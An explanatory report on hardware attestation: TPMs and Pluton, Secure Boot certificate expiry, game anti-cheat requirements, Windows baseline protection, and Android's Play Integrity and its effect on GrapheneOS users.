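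Nobody appears to publish a count of PCs with a TPM. Every PC that officially supports Windows 11 has one, and so do many that still run Windows 10. Some PCs run Windows 11 unofficially without a TPM, but they are probably far fewer than the Windows 10 PCs that have one. A reasonable guess is that well over 70% of Windows PCs now have a TPM. Not all of those TPMs are switched on, and a PC with a TPM may still be unable to satisfy a particular verifier.

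### How Pluton differs from other TPMs

Microsoft announced Pluton in November 2020, after using related technology in the Xbox. Pluton is a security processor on the same piece of silicon as the PC's main processor cores but separate from them. Sakib (2025), in *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor*, explains that it has its own small processor core, memory, random number generator and cryptography circuits. The main cores can communicate with it only through a dedicated interface.

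An attacker who opens a PC's case can target the connection between a separate TPM chip and the processor. Researchers with physical access have extracted secrets from some TPMs, and a talk at SoCal Linux Expo (2026) covered new defences in the Linux kernel. Pluton has no such connection outside the main chip. Many PCs already avoided this weakness by using a firmware TPM, so Pluton's larger change is in who writes the firmware.

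| | Separate TPM | Firmware TPM | Pluton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Its own chip on the motherboard | A protected part of the main chip | A security processor inside the main chip |
| Who writes the firmware | The TPM's maker | The processor's maker | Microsoft |
| Usual source of updates | The PC maker | The PC maker | The PC maker or Windows Update |

Pluton's firmware can be updated in two ways. When the computer starts, Pluton loads the copy of its firmware stored in flash memory on the motherboard, and the PC maker can update this copy. Later, as Windows starts, it loads a newer copy into Pluton if Windows Update has supplied one. Microsoft says the second method lets it add features as well as fix bugs. Pluton checks the firmware's integrity before running it and does not load older versions with known flaws.

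The advantage is real because owners often do not install firmware updates. Microsoft's *Update Your Security Processor (TPM) Firmware* sends people with an affected TPM to their PC maker's website. Microsoft has also rewritten much of Pluton's firmware in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory-handling errors. Sakib says such errors accounted for about 70% of the vulnerabilities Microsoft catalogued in the research that prompted the change.

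PC makers were slow to adopt Pluton. It first appeared in 2022, in Lenovo laptops with AMD's Ryzen 6000 processors. Neowin's *Microsoft Pluton security chip won't be enabled by default on 2022 ThinkPads* reported that Lenovo shipped that year's AMD ThinkPads with Pluton turned off by default. Lenovo's Intel ThinkPads did not support Pluton at launch. Dell also held back, telling reporters it would see how Pluton compared with existing TPMs, according to Windows Central's *Why Dell and Lenovo aren't using Microsoft Pluton for security*.

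By 2026, recent AMD, Intel and Qualcomm chips included Pluton or could run it, and Microsoft said it was on by default in all Copilot+ PCs, its label for computers with a fast built-in AI processor. Most large PC makers, including Dell and Lenovo, sell these machines. Dell's *Oplysninger om Pluton-sikkerhedsprocessor vises ikke i Windows-indstillinger*, a support page last modified in May 2026, lists seven models with Pluton.

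Microsoft lets PC makers use Pluton as the TPM or run it beside a separate TPM as an additional security processor. On some PCs, the owner can choose which one acts as the TPM in the firmware settings. Microsoft is also adding a way for Windows programs to store keys in Pluton when another component is the TPM, so choosing a different TPM doesn't necessarily stop Windows from using Pluton.

### Who controls the Secure Boot keys

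Secure Boot, not Pluton, decides which operating system may start, using a hierarchy of keys in the PC's firmware. Hicks (2025) describes this hierarchy in *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*. The PC maker owns the Platform Key at the top, which authorises the Key Exchange Keys. The holder of a Key Exchange Key can change the lists of accepted and blocked signatures and software.

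All Windows PCs have come with the same set of Microsoft certificates, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. Microsoft can therefore sign changes to both lists on machines from every maker. It also signs boot software for other companies. A Linux distribution normally needs a Microsoft signature on the first program it loads if it is to start on a new PC without the owner changing any settings.

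secret.club wrote that Microsoft had become the "sole owner" of the Secure Boot keys. That is an overstatement, since the PC maker holds the top key and most owners can replace the keys or turn Secure Boot off. Microsoft's own certification rules for Windows 8 required makers of PCs with Intel or AMD processors to offer both choices.

For Windows RT, a version of Windows 8 for tablets with ARM processors, the same rules forbade both. The owner of a Surface RT tablet could not officially start Linux on it, and Windows RT ran only apps from Microsoft's store and the few desktop programs that Microsoft supplied. The tablets sold badly, and in 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million, mostly on unsold stock. Secure Boot worked in much the same way on these tablets as on an ordinary PC, but owners had less control because Microsoft had set different terms for the manufacturers. Microsoft could in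 principle change the terms for PCs too. With Windows 10 it did, letting manufacturers leave out the option to turn off Secure Boot on machines they intended to lock down.

### What happened when the certificates expired

Microsoft issued its first Secure Boot certificates in 2011, and all three expired in 2026.

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Signing changes to the accepted and blocked lists |
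| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Signing other companies' operating systems and hardware drivers |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | Signing the Windows boot loader |

Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) said that PCs without the 2023 replacement certificates would still start and operate normally, and Hicks confirmed in November that they did. These PCs also still receive ordinary Windows updates, but they no longer get new protection for the start-up process. Microsoft can't add newly discovered malicious boot loaders to their blocked lists or send them fixes for the Windows boot manager.

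Most PCs were due to receive the new certificates automatically, but some needed new firmware from their maker first. Notebookcheck reported in May 2026 that some older PCs would get no fix. Administrators commenting on Hicks's guide described computers that stayed "in progress" after repeated restarts, and one administrator was trying to update about a thousand machines. Some firmware rejected Microsoft's new Key Exchange Key. Microsoft advised asking the PC's maker for an update.

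The episode showed a dependence on Microsoft, though a milder one than critics might have expected, because the danger was a gradual loss of protection rather than a sudden lockout. It also showed that Microsoft can't manage the system alone, since a manufacturer that has closed or stopped supporting a model will not supply the firmware.

Linux users depend on the same arrangement. Microsoft has split the certificate for other companies' software into two, one for operating systems and one for the firmware on add-in hardware such as graphics cards. A Linux boot loader that carries only the new signature will not start on a PC that has only the old certificate, unless the owner installs the new one or turns Secure Boot off. Without those options, Microsoft's change of certificate could determine whether an old computer can run a new version of an operating system that Microsoft doesn't make.

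### Replacing the signature algorithms

The 2026 change replaced old keys with new ones for existing kinds of signature. Replacing the signature algorithm would be harder. According to Sakib, Pluton has hardware for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two families that TPM signatures have usually relied on. A large enough quantum computer could forge both kinds of signature. Hicks notes that Microsoft has published requirements for a post-quantum version of Secure Boot, which will bring another set of certificates.

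Secure Boot certificates are data in rewritable memory, so a PC maker can replace them and add code to check the new signatures. The TPM's endorsement key is harder to replace. An update might let an existing TPM generate a post-quantum key, if it has enough memory and speed, but the TPM's maker would have to certify that key. The maker would first have to establish that the request came from one of its own TPMs, and the obvious evidence is the old endorsement key. Attackers who can break the old algorithm can forge that evidence, so the maker has to certify the new key before the algorithm is broken.

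Some keys cannot be changed. Pluton starts from read-only memory, which is fixed at the factory, and then loads firmware after verifying its integrity. If the code in such memory accepts only a kind of signature that attackers have learned to forge, they can supply their own firmware, and no update can correct the code, so the owner would need a new chip. Measured boot's fingerprints are less exposed because hash functions such as SHA-256 hold up much better against quantum computers.

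In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm, so it is unclear from the statement whether TPM keys are at risk. They said the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected.

### Testing the critics' claims

Many critics who had seen Palladium fail in the early 2000s saw Windows 11 as a second attempt. secret.club argued that Microsoft's old plan had stalled because most home PCs had no TPM, and that the new requirement would change that. "It's not about you; it's about them," the group wrote. Chao-Kuei Hung, a professor in Taiwan, made a similar argument in an essay for the GNU Project, *You, the Problem TPM2 Solves* (2022). Hung argued that film companies, games companies and exam supervisors had all failed to control people who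 control their own computers, and that the TPM solves that problem for them.

Some of the specific claims are wrong. Defective by Design said that most major streaming services use the TPM to decrypt video. Garrett replied that TPMs are nowhere near fast enough. The TPM in the laptop he was using in 2013 took 1.5 seconds to load a key and decrypt five bytes. Streaming services rely on the graphics hardware for decryption. A TPM would have to return the decrypted video to the operating system, where the owner could more easily save it. secret.club's warning that people without a TPM would lose access to 4K video is wrong for the same reason.

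In *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*, Garrett (2025) adds that he does not know Microsoft's motive for the requirement, and he accepts that there are good reasons to object to hardware requirements that Windows 11 does not strictly need. The successful unofficial installations support that objection, but they do not show that Microsoft's motive was DRM.

Hung compares the TPM's keys to fingerprints because each is unique and hard to forge. This fits the endorsement key better than the attestation keys, since an owner can use a different one for each service. Hung also expected the TPM to end Netflix password sharing. Netflix began restricting sharing widely in 2023, but it used information such as IP addresses and account activity.

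Hung's larger prediction was that verifiers would gradually become stricter. They would first reject free firmware and home-made virtual machines (simulated computers that run inside a real one), then all but a few versions of Linux. Eventually they would accept only applications from Microsoft's store, and Microsoft would remove its competitors from it. The later steps have not happened, and Windows 11 still runs programs from anywhere. The first steps are more plausible. Software can imitate a TPM well enough to install Windows 11 in a virtual machine, but the imitation has no manufacturer's certificate, so a strict verifier could reject it. Hung also named anti-cheat software for games as a likely early user of attestation, and some PC games now check the machine before they run.

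The critics' best point concerns infrastructure. In *A short introduction to TPMs* (2013), Garrett, writing as mjg59, concluded that TPMs were probably no threat to freedom "at the moment" because many PCs lacked one, most TPMs had no manufacturer's certificate, and no public intermediary existed to certify attestation keys. His reasoning was sound then, but much of it no longer applies. The Windows 11 rule has removed most of the first obstacle, certificates have become common, and Microsoft runs a certifying service for Windows.

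### Whether Pluton adds new power

secret.club called Pluton a potential "dream come true" for companies that wanted to control a PC as completely as an Xbox. Garrett argued in 2022 that Pluton, in the form then on sale, was no threat to software freedom, because it gave Microsoft little that it could not already do with an ordinary TPM. Sakib's description supports him on the main technical point. Pluton does not intercept the code that runs on the main processor and does not choose the operating system.

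Microsoft's control of Pluton's firmware probably poses little additional risk to Windows users. The company can already replace any part of Windows through the same update service, so it would gain little by hiding a restriction in Pluton. A computer that runs only Linux does not use Windows Update, so it keeps the copy of the firmware stored on the motherboard.

Pluton differs from a separate TPM in two important ways. It can gain functions beyond the TPM standard through later updates, so an assessment of it today may not hold in five years. It should also be harder to attack physically, including for the PC's owner. Microsoft says that secrets in Pluton are much harder to remove even for someone with "complete physical possession of the PC". Safford's 2002 argument that the TPM was badly suited to DRM would therefore be weaker for a PC with Pluton. Garrett seems right about Pluton as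 manufacturers have shipped it, but a company that wanted to restrict owners would find it a better starting point than a separate chip.

### Why ordinary PCs are hard to attest

Garrett's other argument concerns the reference values a verifier needs to recognize a good PC. *What does Remote Attestation buy you* explains that much of the event log follows a common specification, including the fingerprints of boot programs and the Secure Boot settings. The entries for the PC's own firmware differ from one maker to another, and most makers do not describe them. Some publish only the final register value, in a text file that accompanies an update. If that value does not match, it does not show which entry caused the difference.

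If a maker has sold 200 models and issued five firmware versions for each, a verifier needs 1,000 sets of reference values for that company alone, and more if owners have changed settings or added a graphics card with its own firmware. A strict verifier that lacks the set for an honest customer's computer will reject that customer. A cloud company can avoid this problem because it chooses its own servers, but a bank has to deal with whatever computers its customers own.

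A bank could also ignore the firmware's fingerprints and check only that Secure Boot is on, that the accepted keys are the usual ones and that the computer started an approved Windows boot loader. The entries recording these facts vary far less between PCs, partly because every Windows PC has come with the same Microsoft certificates. This check would turn away most people running an altered boot loader or another operating system. It could miss a PC whose firmware had sent the TPM false measurements from the start, though tampering with firmware in this way takes more skill.

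The difficulty Garrett describes therefore protects owners mainly from services that require a full account of the machine. Confirming only a standard Windows start-up is much easier, and the spread of Windows 11 has made it easier still.

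## Games and other programs that check a PC before they run

Publishers of some popular online games now check how a home PC started up before they let its owner play. In a shooting game, the publisher's server sends each PC the positions of nearby opponents, so that the PC can draw them as soon as they come into view. A cheat program that reads those positions from memory can show its user the opponents behind a wall. To prevent this, the publisher needs to hide the positions from the PC's owner. Schoen conceded that attestation could not help games companies do this if owners could override it.

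Early anti-cheat software ran as an ordinary program. Cheat writers responded by moving their code into the Windows kernel, where it could hide from that software, and several publishers followed with kernel drivers of their own. Kernel code that loads first can deceive code that loads later, so Riot Games designed Vanguard, the anti-cheat system for its shooter Valorant, to load as Windows starts. A cheat could still load before Windows, but Secure Boot blocks most cheats that try to, and the TPM can supply evidence that Secure Boot was on.

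### What the games require

Sims reported in *Valorant's anti-cheat system requires TPM 2.0 and secure boot on Windows 11* that people testing Windows 11 in September 2021 found that Valorant would not run on it without TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot. The requirement did not apply to Windows 10. A player whose Secure Boot is off may see the message "Initial Attestation Failure: Secure Boot Requirement Not Met", according to GINX TV's *Valorant Initial Attestation Failure Error*.

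Riot did not explain at the time how Vanguard used the TPM. Digital Trends guessed that it was to enforce hardware bans. A banned cheater can open a new account and fake the serial numbers of the PC's parts, but an endorsement key with a manufacturer's certificate is much harder to fake. If the guess is right, Riot would be using the TPM to recognise a particular computer, which separate attestation keys were meant to prevent.

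Activision went further in November 2025 with *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, which requires TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on PCs. Activision said Microsoft's Azure attestation service would check both remotely. Microsoft has owned Activision since 2023, so one company supplies the operating system, runs the attestation service and owns the game that can block the player.

| Game and anti-cheat system | What a Windows PC needs | Who judges the start-up |
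|---|---|---|
| Valorant (Vanguard) | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on Windows 11 | Riot has published little detail |
| League of Legends (Vanguard) | TPM 2.0 on Windows 11, but not Secure Boot | Riot has published little detail |
| Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 (Ricochet) | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot | Microsoft's servers |
| Battlefield 6 (Javelin) | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot | EA describes a Secure Boot check but does not appear to have described a remote verifier |

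Any Windows program can check whether Secure Boot is on, but a cheat that controls the kernel can change the result. Having a remote verifier judge the PC avoids this problem, because the cheat can't change a record that the TPM has signed for the verifier.

The requirements have become common enough that PC makers publish help with them. Dell tells customers in *Alienware Computers Do Not Meet the Requirements to Play Games*, a support page for its gaming PCs, that games now commonly require a TPM and Secure Boot and may run attestation checks before they start.

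### What the checks cost players

No publisher seems to have counted the people it shut out, though EA, the publisher of Battlefield 6, came closest. EA reported that the share of PC players with Secure Boot working rose from a little over 60% to more than 90% during the game's public test in August 2025. It later said that about 1.5% could not turn it on, a figure that excludes anyone who read the requirements and never tried the game. Christian Buhl, the game's technical director, said he wished the game did not have to require Secure Boot and acknowledged that the requirement stopped some people from playing.

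Changing the settings can also stop Windows from starting, as some players found when they turned on TPM 2.0 after Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends in 2024. PC Gamer's *We have not confirmed any instance of Vanguard bricking anyone's hardware* explains that many motherboards prompt the user to switch to a newer start-up mode at the same time, and Windows can't start in that mode from a disk with the older partition format. Microsoft offers a free tool that converts most such disks without erasing them. Riot said fewer than 0.03% of players had reported problems with Vanguard. It did not require Secure Boot for League of Legends, apparently because many of the game's players have older PCs.

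### Whether cheating fell

Publishers report good results. Activision said that 97% of the cheaters it detected in the Black Ops 7 public test were stopped within 30 minutes of their first sign-in, and that fewer than 1% of cheating attempts reached a match. EA said that about 98% of Battlefield 6 matches around the game's launch had no cheaters. Riot has said that fewer than 1% of ranked Valorant games have a cheater.

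It is impossible to tell from these figures how much Secure Boot or attestation contributed. A publisher can count only the cheaters it detects, and all three companies also use kernel drivers and analyse how people play. EA reported blocking 330,000 attempts to cheat or tamper in the first two days of its test, which could reflect strong defences, a large number of attackers or both. Players were posting videos of working cheats within days, and EA said it never intended Secure Boot as a "silver bullet". The requirement probably removed the cheats that were easiest to hide and made the others more expensive.

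The more expensive cheats use extra hardware. A player can plug in a card that reads the PC's memory directly and sends it to a second computer, which displays the opponents' positions. All the software on the first PC is genuine, so its TPM reports an ordinary start-up. A component called the IOMMU can limit which parts of memory an add-in card can reach. But in December 2025, Riot disclosed that some motherboards from ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock reported this protection as on without setting it up properly early in the start-up. The manufacturers issued new firmware, and Riot began requiring some players to install it.

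The PC owners trying to get around attestation in that episode wanted only to win a game, yet they bought special hardware and found a gap in the products of four large manufacturers. Riot could respond because players had to connect to its servers for every match. The publisher of a program that works offline could not have done so.

### Linux players

Vanguard, Ricochet and Javelin have no Linux versions. League of Legends worked unofficially on Linux, through software that imitates Windows, until Riot added Vanguard. Riot said that just over 800 people a day were playing that way. EA blocked Linux from the shooter Apex Legends in 2024, saying that cheat makers were using Linux to avoid detection. Linux accounted for about 3% of users on Steam, the largest PC games shop, in late 2025.

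The lack of a driver already excludes these players, so attestation is not yet their main obstacle, but it would make the exclusion harder to get around. Programmers could once make Linux respond to a game as Windows would, much as Samba's developers did with file servers, but they cannot make a TPM sign a record showing that Windows started when it did not.

A publisher could choose to accept a few signed versions of Linux, but Linux users can build their own kernels, and a cheater could use one to read the game's memory. The publisher would have to refuse all home-built kernels, including those of hobbyists, or pay to study each one. This is close to the problem Schoen described in 2004.

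People who turned Secure Boot off to install Linux alongside Windows can't play Battlefield 6, according to TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026). Some of them could turn Secure Boot back on and keep both systems, because many Linux distributions start with a boot loader that Microsoft has signed.

### Windows baseline protection

Each publisher had to build its own checks, which deterred most other software companies from adding them. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft announced a ready-made check. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) describes a single true-or-false result that Windows computes for the whole PC. Members of the Windows Insider Program, Microsoft's public testing scheme, can already try it, and Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

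The result is "true" only if a PC meets all eight criteria below. Windows already includes all these protections. Many owners never think about them, but each has drawbacks for some people.

| Criterion | What it does | Who might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Security processor | Protects sensitive data with dedicated hardware, such as a TPM | The owner of an old PC |
| Secure Boot | Helps stop malicious software from loading at start-up | Somebody who starts an unsigned operating system |
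| Virtualization-based security | Isolates critical processes from the rest of Windows | The owner of a PC with virtualization turned off |
| Memory integrity | Keeps malicious code out of protected parts of Windows | A player who wants a faster game |
| Signed drivers only | Blocks drivers without a signature | A hobbyist testing a home-made driver |
| Windows-certified drivers | Blocks drivers that do not meet Microsoft's signing rules for hardware | The owner of an old device with an uncertified driver |
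| Kernel debugger protection | Stops debugging tools from bypassing Windows security | A researcher studying the Windows kernel |
| Vulnerable driver protection | Blocks drivers with known security holes | The user of a hardware utility that relies on one |

Half of the list concerns drivers and kernel debugging because cheats and malware often enter the kernel through them. If Windows refuses to load a cheat's own driver, the cheat can install a reputable company's signed driver that has a security hole, and use the hole to run its code. The last criterion blocks the vulnerable drivers that Microsoft knows about.

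Some players may fail the check because they followed Microsoft's 2022 suggestion to turn off memory integrity to speed up games. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft will expand Windows 11 Memory Integrity feature to more PCs* notes that the feature slows games on some systems. Windows began turning it on automatically on more PCs in October 2026, but TechSpot reports that Windows leaves the setting alone on PCs where somebody turned it off by hand, so those PCs will fail.

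Windows calculates the result when the PC starts, using measurements from the security processor. Nobody can turn off any of the eight protections without restarting the PC, so a program needs to request the result only once. This partly makes up for the fact that the measurements in an ordinary quote may be out of date. A result from the morning is still correct about these eight settings in the afternoon, although malware may have exploited some other flaw since.

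### Three ways to read the result

Schoolyear, which makes exam software, is testing the feature and plans to check students' PCs before an exam. The three ways of reading the result differ when a student's PC has memory integrity turned off.

The simplest check is a state query, in which the exam program checks whether baseline protection is active in Windows and finds that it isn't. The program can then request a detailed report, which lists memory integrity as missing. The student opens the new page in the Windows settings and presses a button that turns on memory integrity and restarts the PC. Windows can't turn on Secure Boot by itself, so a student whose PC lacked it would have to turn it on in the firmware settings, using instructions from a QR code.

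Both of these answers come from the student's own computer, so a skilled student could alter the exam program to treat "no" as "yes". The third option is a hardware-backed attestation token, a signed result that Schoolyear could check on its own servers. A student who altered the program still could not produce a valid token.

The password manager 1Password, which is also testing the feature, could use a state query to warn customers that malware might access their passwords. Customers have no reason to falsify the answer, although malware might. Exam companies and games publishers have to expect some customers to cheat, so they have the strongest reason to require the token.

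With the token, developers would also avoid most of the work that Garrett described in checking ordinary PCs, but they would have to accept Microsoft's definition of a secure PC.

### How the bar can rise

Microsoft calls the eight criteria "the floor, not the ceiling" and has said it will add more as threats change. Each set of criteria has a version number, so a developer can tell which one a PC has met. Suppose a second version, in 2029, required a feature found only in newer processors. A PC from 2020 might still meet the first version. Its owner would lose access only to programs whose developers required the second, and would have to buy another PC to run them.

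Developers can therefore use the version numbers to be lenient, but they do not have to. Microsoft has promised to explain later how it will choose new criteria. That explanation matters more than the present list, which most recent PCs can meet by changing settings.

### What happens to a PC that fails

WinFuture's *Baseline Protection* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, developers can decide whether their applications start or refuse access on a PC that fails the check. Estadão's *Windows 11 terá nova forma de verificar segurança antes de abrir apps* mentions that a program could also show a warning or turn off only its sensitive features. If only those features were off, the owner could still use the rest of the program and would probably object less than one who was locked out.

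The companies testing the feature include Adobe, 1Password, Schoolyear, Raycast (which makes a program launcher) and Blizzard, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs the games service Battle.net. Estadão also lists Epic Games. TechSpot and WinFuture found that none of the companies they named had announced plans to lock out PCs that fail the check.

### Unsigned programs and the February plan

The two signature criteria apply only to drivers, so a PC can pass while running ordinary programs that nobody has signed. Microsoft announced a broader plan, Windows Baseline Security Mode, in February 2026. According to OODA Loop's *Microsoft to Enable ‘Windows Baseline Security’ With New Runtime Integrity Safeguards*, Windows would by default let only properly signed software run, though users and administrators could make exceptions.

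Microsoft paired the plan with prompts that ask for the user's consent when a program tries to access sensitive resources. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Windows Baseline Security Mode and User Transparency and Consent* quotes Logan Iyer, a Microsoft engineer, as writing that Windows must "remain an open platform and be secure by default". The right to make exceptions reconciles the two aims, because an owner could still allow a friend's unsigned program to run.

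But the February plan would also let developers check whether the protections were on and whether the owner had made exceptions. If Microsoft later added application signing to the baseline, owners would still have the right to allow an unsigned program, but allowing even one might make their PC fail the check, and a bank or publisher could then keep its own program from running there. Microsoft has not announced such a requirement, and the November version does not contain one. Microsoft describes that version as the first phase of the work it outlined in February.

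### Fewer intrusive checks, or more refusals

Microsoft's case for a common signal is strongest where it would replace publishers' own checks, which can be dangerous. Killian's *Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC* (2026) reports that Microsoft is urging developers to drop their own checks, such as those that games make on driver signatures. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that criminals had used the anti-cheat driver from Genshin Impact to shut down antivirus software before installing ransomware. A yes-or-no result from Windows gives a publisher much less access to the PC than a kernel driver does.

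However, publishers would probably keep their anti-cheat drivers, which are the most intrusive software involved. The baseline result shows that certain protections are on, while a driver also looks for cheats as the game runs. A publisher could stop writing its own test for Secure Boot and keep everything else. Owners would benefit from fewer badly written checks.

TechSpot argues that lockouts become much easier to set up when developers can request a ready-made answer about a PC, so far more developers could start doing so. A developer that refuses PCs has to pay for building the check and also loses the customers whose PCs fail it. Suppose a program has a million customers who each pay $20 a year, and refusing unprotected PCs would save its developer $500,000 a year in fraud. If 10% of the customers fail the check and leave, the developer loses $2 million a year, which is more than it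 saves. If only 1% fail and leave, it loses $200,000 and refusal is profitable.

When one company refuses PCs without these protections, some owners turn them on to keep using its product, so the next company to refuse loses fewer customers. This has already happened on a small scale among Battlefield 6 players, whose rate of working Secure Boot rose by about 30 percentage points during one test. Microsoft's new settings button should have a similar effect. This is good for security, since those PCs become harder to infect. It also means that fewer companies need the business of the remaining owners, who may have old hardware or good reasons for a different setup.

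The harm depends on which developers adopt the check. A player locked out of one game can choose another, but a designer who can't open Adobe's programs may be unable to work. Microsoft could reduce the harm by advising developers to use the least severe response that solves their problem and by keeping older versions of the baseline valid for many years, though developers could still choose to be stricter.

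Even a strict developer would learn little from the baseline about what the owner does with the PC, because none of the eight criteria covers which ordinary programs or AI models run on it. A PC could pass the check while running an open-weight model, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the parameters are ordinary data and the program that runs the model needs no special driver. A student's PC could pass while such a model answered the exam questions in another window, and Schoolyear would need separate software to prevent this.

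## Android's Play Integrity and Google's attempt to bring attestation to the web

Android developers have had a ready-made check similar to Windows baseline protection for years, and some use it to refuse phones outright. In 2026, users of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, reported that Volkswagen's app would no longer control their cars. According to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026), Volkswagen's support staff replied that the app relies on "certified Android standards"; Google decides which phones are certified.

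Google publishes the source code for the core of Android, so anyone can build a version of it. Most phone makers outside China also license Google's apps and services, but GrapheneOS and LineageOS, two of the best-known alternatives, do not. Apps use Play Integrity, Google's attestation service, to distinguish licensed systems from unlicensed ones. It replaced SafetyNet, which Google began retiring in 2022 and shut down in January 2025.

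### From the app's request to Google's verdict

Suppose a customer opens a banking app to send money, and the bank uses Play Integrity:

1. The bank's server creates a random number and sends it to the app.
2. The app passes the number to Google Play services, Google's background software on the phone.
3. That software gathers evidence about the phone and sends it to Google's servers.
4. Google judges the evidence and returns a signed verdict containing the random number.
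5. The app forwards the verdict to the bank's server, which decides whether to allow the payment.

The phone is the attester, Google is the verifier and the bank is the relying party. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes SafetyNet as working in much the same way. The last step has to happen on the bank's server, because someone who has altered the phone can also alter the app. *A Large-Scale Study on the Prevalence and Usage of TEE-based Features* (2023) cites earlier research that found 62 apps using SafetyNet, none of which implemented its checks correctly.

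According to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, developers can use the verdict to check whether the app is an unmodified copy that Google Play recognises, whether the user's account was used to install or pay for it there, and whether the phone is a genuine certified device.

### The three levels

Google grades phones at three levels, and in May 2025 it made all three depend on hardware evidence on phones running Android 13 or later. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the new rules and an estimate of how many positive responses each change would remove.

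| Level | What the phone needs | Estimated fall in positive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Real Android hardware that can attest to its keys, even if the owner has altered the system | About 0.4% |
| Device | A locked boot loader and a certified system from the phone's maker | About 0.4% |
| Strong | Everything the device level needs, plus security updates from the last year | About 14.5% |

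The hardware evidence comes from key attestation, a feature of the phone's protected key store. When an app asks for a new key, the hardware creates one and signs a certificate that describes the phone's state. On phones with Google Play services, the certificate chain leads back to a Google root key, as Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* explains. Leaked device keys have let altered phones pass as genuine, and Google has responded by revoking such keys and automatically changing verdicts when it sees evidence of a compromise.

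Before the change, Google relied partly on software signals, which an altered system can fake more easily than hardware-backed ones. Relying on hardware let Google collect about 90% fewer signals for the default verdict, so the stricter check is also better for privacy.

The large drop at the strong level probably comes from the new rule on updates. Google published sample code for developers who preferred the old standard, which accepts the device level on newer phones. It also warned that the one-year condition "might change in the future". Like Microsoft with its baseline, Google can tighten the requirements for a label while apps continue to request the same one.

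### How far apps rely on it

Recent figures for the share of apps that require Play Integrity are missing, even for banking and government apps. Google is in the best position to count these apps because it answers every request. The count of 62 apps that used SafetyNet comes from research on an older service and doesn't show how many apps use Play Integrity now. Another study cited in *A Large-Scale Study* searched 112,886 apps and found only five that used key attestation directly. That count is also old, but it is consistent with Google's advice to developers, which recommends Play Integrity as the way to benefit from key attestation.

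devtake reports that GrapheneOS's list of apps affected by Play Integrity checks includes government services such as Australia's myGov and Brazil's gov.br. In 2024 the login-code app Authy began enforcing the check, and GrapheneOS users reported that the app stopped working properly.

Some apps block only some of their features. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) collects reports from customers of ASN, a Dutch bank. On GrapheneOS, the bank's app still shows their accounts, but since mid-October 2026 it has intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment system. As of 8 November, the site that published the reports had found no announcement from the bank.

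Google Wallet's contactless payments do not work on GrapheneOS. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the project named substitutes in Europe, Australia, Japan and Latin America. North America, where about 35% of its users live, has few. A failed check can therefore rule out paying by phone in some countries and be only a small nuisance in others.

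Google suggests that developers use the verdict in milder ways, such as asking for extra proof of identity when somebody creates an account on a less trusted phone, or putting players with such phones on the same game server.

### A GrapheneOS phone at the bank

GrapheneOS can prove its integrity to a bank that uses the phone's hardware attestation directly. On Google's Pixel 9, for example, the owner unlocks the boot loader, installs GrapheneOS along with the project's public key, and locks the boot loader again. The phone then checks the system against that key each time it starts.

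A bank using key attestation would receive a certificate showing that the phone had verified its system against a key the owner installed. The certificate would also contain the key's fingerprint, which the bank could check against the list for 21 Pixel models in GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide*. The fingerprint for a Pixel 9, for example, begins 9e6a8f3e. If a thief had replaced GrapheneOS with an altered copy signed by somebody else, the fingerprint would be different. The certificate would also identify the banking app and give the date of the system's latest security update.

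Android's certificate identifies the key that signed the system rather than the system's exact contents, so the fingerprint stays the same after an update. This avoids the problem Garrett described with PC firmware, where each version needs its own reference values.

Play Integrity gives a different answer about the same phone. GrapheneOS has a locked boot loader but is not a certified system from the phone's maker, so it fails the device level. It then fails the strong level automatically, however recent its updates are. Under Google's rules, four phones with Android 13 or later would score as follows, assuming that each has Google Play installed:

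| Phone | Basic | Device | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's certified Android, updated last month | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Maker's certified Android, last updated two years ago | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GrapheneOS, updated last month | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Android altered by its owner, with an unlocked boot loader | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A bank that requires the device level would accept the phone with two years of unpatched security holes and refuse the up-to-date GrapheneOS phone. Google's levels also put GrapheneOS in the same group as a system its owner has altered, although the hardware can distinguish them.

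### Who writes the list of approved systems

Google's definition of a certified device explains the result. A certified phone must have passed hundreds of compatibility tests, must follow Android's security model, and must have shipped with Play Protect, Google's anti-malware software. GrapheneOS does not license Google's software, so better security alone could not get it certified. This supports the project's complaint that apps using Play Integrity enforce Google's business interests.

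The GrapheneOS project goes too far when it says that concerns about security or fraud could never justify refusing its operating system. A bank that has never examined GrapheneOS has some reason for caution, and Google's tests do provide evidence about the systems Google tests. But the bank could get good evidence about GrapheneOS with modest effort, and Play Integrity gives it no way to use that evidence.

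Shawn Willden, a Google engineer who works on Android's hardware security, defended the present policy in 2024. "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad," he wrote, according to Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans* (2024). He added that his team and some managers liked the idea of certifying good unofficial systems, but too few people used them to justify the work. In 2004, Schoen predicted almost exactly this obstacle for minor systems. The owner override he proposed would let a GrapheneOS user make their phone report itself as a standard Pixel, but Android has no such feature.

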